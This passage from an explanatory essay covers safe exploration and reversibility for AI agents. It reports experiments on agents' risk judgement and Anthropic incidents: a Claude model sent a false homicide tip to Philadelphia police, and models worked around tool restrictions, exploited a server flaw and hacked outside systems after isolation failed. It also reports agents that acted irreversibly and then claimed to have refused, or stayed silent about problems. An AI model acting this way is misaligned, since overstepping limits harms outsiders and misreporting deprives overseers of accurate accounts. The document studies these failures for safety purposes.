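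The limits that matter are also often social or legal, and the software an agent uses may not reflect them. For example, a browser handles a form for reporting a crime in much the same way as a form for reporting a broken link.

### Cheap copies, but no stall warning

Software has a large advantage over aircraft because an engineer can copy a database, let an agent experiment on the copy and then discard the copy. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for abandoning an approach. The tool returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. A controller that loses a damaged aircraft at 240 knots cannot go back to 260 knots and use what it learned.

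An isolated copy of the system is a good place for what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called bounded exploration, in which an agent may do anything within a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm. The paper's example was a quadcopter flying high enough that a person or another program would have time to rescue it.

Aircraft often have a quantity that shrinks gradually as danger approaches, but software agents acting outside the copy lack one. *POLAR* (Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1 meant to measure how far a tool call can be undone. In the table below, w is a weight attached to the description of the remedy, and the examples are made up.

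| What can reverse the call | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another call that exactly undoes it | w | Adding a calendar entry |
| Another call that makes up for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) | A booking with a 20% cancellation fee |
| A reversal that works only within some bound | w within the bound, otherwise 0 | A purchase with a 24-hour refund |
| Nothing, because it uses something up | 0 | Redeeming a voucher |
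| Nothing, because it has an effect outside the system | 0 | Sending an email |

If w is 1, the purchase scores 1 a minute before the refund deadline and 0 a minute after it. This jump breaks the smoothness assumption behind SafeOpt and similar methods. The score also measures reversibility, not harm, so a thank-you email and a false accusation both get 0. Blocking every call that scores 0 would therefore prevent the agent from sending any email.

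Such a score also depends on accurate tool descriptions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory under the specification, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). If a destructive tool is labelled read-only, a filter that relies on the label will let the action through.

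An operator can raise some limits on an AI agent gradually, for example by letting it spend $10, checking the purchases, and then allowing $20. But many of the worst actions, such as publishing a private document, have no smaller version to try first.

### Can agents tell which actions are risky?

An agent could avoid much of the danger by asking a person before it does anything risky. Amodei and colleagues noted that this only works if the agent can judge well which actions are risky. Several experiments in 2026 tested that judgement.

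Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, studied a case in which reading information can itself cause harm. The agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. It could not change any fact it had already read, so reading a "trap" record could prevent the change it needed to make. The testbed had 60 such worlds, and a solver computed the best strategy for each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes and succeeded less often because of it. DeepSeek Flash rarely read it.

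The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading a record locked nothing. After reading a trap record, they almost always gave up the locked change, or attempted it while stating that it would fail. Evidently they could work out what a record locked, but they often did so too late. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules cut their trap reads by a third to a half, and placing the same reminder on every record removed most of them. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

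Time travel is artificial, but a single-use link creates a similar problem because it stops working once someone opens it. The result suggests that warning an agent at each risky step works much better than telling it once, at the start, to be careful.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents whose tools returned incomplete results, so a request might match a second item the agent had not seen. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four agents acted more often by 21 to 44 percentage points under one kind of incomplete output, and three by 29 to 38 points under another.

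It makes sense to act more freely when a mistake can be reversed, as long as someone finds out about the mistake. But in one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the cancellation was irreversible, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

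*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of paired tasks, found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It also found that the ability to hold back improves largely independently of the ability to do the task, so a more capable agent will not necessarily be better at holding back.

### A test that reached the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of actions that the company had not intended its Claude models to take. The models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each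 agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents Anthropic found or transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often such incidents happen.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model submitted the form without a name or contact details.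 The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to websites or register on them, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. But the company said its instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anyone who had thought of police tip forms would surely have excluded them. Amodei and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that hand-written rules can miss dangers their writers don't foresee.

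Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October, called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Late detection also weakens any plan to proceed by cautious trials, because a system could run a thousand more trials in the 72 days before anyone notices a bad result.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the 2016 definition of an accident, in which a system built for a designer's task "produced harmful and unexpected results". The false tip arguably fits this definition. It caused little harm, but only because it went to spam, which was not one of Anthropic's precautions.

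The models did not choose any of these actions in order to learn. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content for its task when it wrote the tip. It describes most of the other behaviours as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. But what the developers were doing resembled exploration. They ran a live system partly to find out how it behaves, could not predict everything it would do, and exposed people outside the company to the result. They also learn from what they find. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

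Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When it tested its new tools on the cases in the report, they blocked every one. This test was necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block an unforeseen action, because the designers already knew what the tools had to block.

### When isolation fails

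Isolating an AI agent protects outsiders only if the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. This mistake removed the isolation, and it also meant that Claude's main reason for acting boldly was false.

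A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these four incidents. The fourth was in runs that also had internet access but that the scan had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the task was to break into something and the testers had disabled the safeguards that protect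 released models. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

### What can an isolated test predict?

The Philadelphia failure would have been easy to find offline. The model could have written the same invented tip on a saved copy of the page with a disconnected form, and Anthropic would have learned the same thing without involving the police. Copies also make rare failures easier to catch. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 10,000, then 30,000 isolated runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once, and no flight-test programme could run that many trials.

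However, a copy contains only what its makers could reproduce. They can save a web page, but usually not the program behind it on someone else's server, so a copy would probably not have contained the server flaw that Claude exploited. *Small agents should know what their tools do* explains another method, ToolEmu, which replaces the real tools with a language model that imitates them. Risky actions then have no real consequences, but the imitation may leave out consequences that the model does not predict.

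An agent might also behave differently when its surroundings look artificial. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of one incident to give clearer signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. In that case, the model's behaviour in isolation would have been a fair guide to its behaviour in the real world, but one transcript cannot establish a general rule. Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything.

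*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. As a compromise, developers can let an agent read live websites while separate software holds back anything it tries to send. They would then see the false tip without it reaching the police. But reading can also have effects, as Zhang's experiment illustrates, and the developers cannot observe what the agent would have done after a real reply.
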